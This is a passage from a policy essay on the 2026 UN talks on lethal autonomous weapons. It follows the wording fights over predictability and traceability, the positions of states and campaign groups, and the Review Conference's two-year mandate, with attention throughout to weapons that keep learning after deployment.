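The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened provisions that had wide support. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability,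 or design and development.

Those four words had already been removed once. In January some observers complained that the December draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language must have returned at least in part, because on 3 September Armenia welcomed the revised text's safeguards on reliability. About a day and a half later, the four words were gone again. The chair had warned delegates that one paragraph contained terms that some governments did not regard as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and the four words were probably among them.

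These are serious losses for learning systems. The thousands of failure-free runs in a test programme measure reliability. Traceability would have given a basis for asking armies to record who taught a weapon and what they taught it. The deletion of design and development may matter even more, because a frozen model has finished learning before anyone uses it.

If it survived the last round of changes, the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate would serve some of the same purpose, because users can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. The chair's summary of the adopted report is fairly reassuring on this point. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from later in September, he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

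That requirement is looser than the December version, which would have required states to ensure that the weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". The chair had explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure. He is right, but a specialist given a month in a laboratory may understand a weapon that nobody in the unit using it understands.

The chair also recorded that he read the group's description of an autonomous weapon as depending on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. This reading makes the description easier to apply to weapons that change after delivery. A remotely operated drone falls outside the description while a pilot has to choose its targets, but it would fall inside if a software update enabled it to choose them itself, even if its manufacturer still sold it as a reconnaissance drone.

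He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that selects from a category is an autonomous weapon on his reading. Learning matters most for this kind of weapon, because the recogniser's training determines what counts as part of the category.

### Whether existing law is enough

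The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already governs how armies fight. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Türkiye take a similar view. This argument has some merit. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a soldier, a hand-written rule or a learned policy chose the target. A detailed rule about "real-time machine learning" could also look dated in ten years. But existing law gives no guidance on how far a weapon may change before someone has to test and review it again.

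At the group's session in March, the American delegation would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations considered this too weak. For systems that learn, the American phrase puts the emphasis on the commander's state of mind. The commander who took the robot with the lesson about white pickups into a second valley may have acted in good faith and with reasonable care, because nothing in the records mentioned the lesson. A standard of control raises the harder question of whether the commander knew enough about the weapon to limit what it did.

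Varella also recalls a dispute from a few weeks before the session, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to relax its terms of use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Because he objected to the reliability of current models, his argument would apply as much to a frozen model as to one that keeps learning.

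Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It added, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Learning might conceivably help, if a weapon's recognition software got better at telling tractors from tanks during a war. But if each state chose its own form of control, one could let a weapon relearn its targets and count an off switch as human control.

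Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, support a treaty and have warned that autonomous weapons may behave unpredictably and make fatal errors. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ban on uncontrollable weapons would probably cover a robot that learns to select targets, but might not cover one that learns to cross terrain. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the coalition also asked for the provisions on reviews and testing to become binding.

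The unpredictability argument is well founded for weapons that learn in the field, but less convincing when campaigners apply it to autonomous weapons in general, as they sometimes do. A simple system that fires at incoming rockets over an empty sea can be quite predictable without any human intervention. The ICRC allows for this by seeking a ban only on unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. In August ICRC lawyers and diplomats called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, while asking for several additions.

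### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. They included 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority, but decisions require consensus. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule and called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

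The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which is held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Most countries favoured one, but the United States and Russia opposed it, and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

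Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference settled on the word "elaborate". The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument "is still open", A News reported. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

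The conference's president said that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. States will need to decide where weapons that learn fit in that division. The group can start from the September report. A government can again propose that the text refer to predictability or traceability, but another government can again have those words removed because the consensus rule still applies.

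Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments tired of its consensus rule did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The ICRC points out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A treaty made outside the CCW could contain a much stricter clause on learning, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine ban or the cluster munitions ban.
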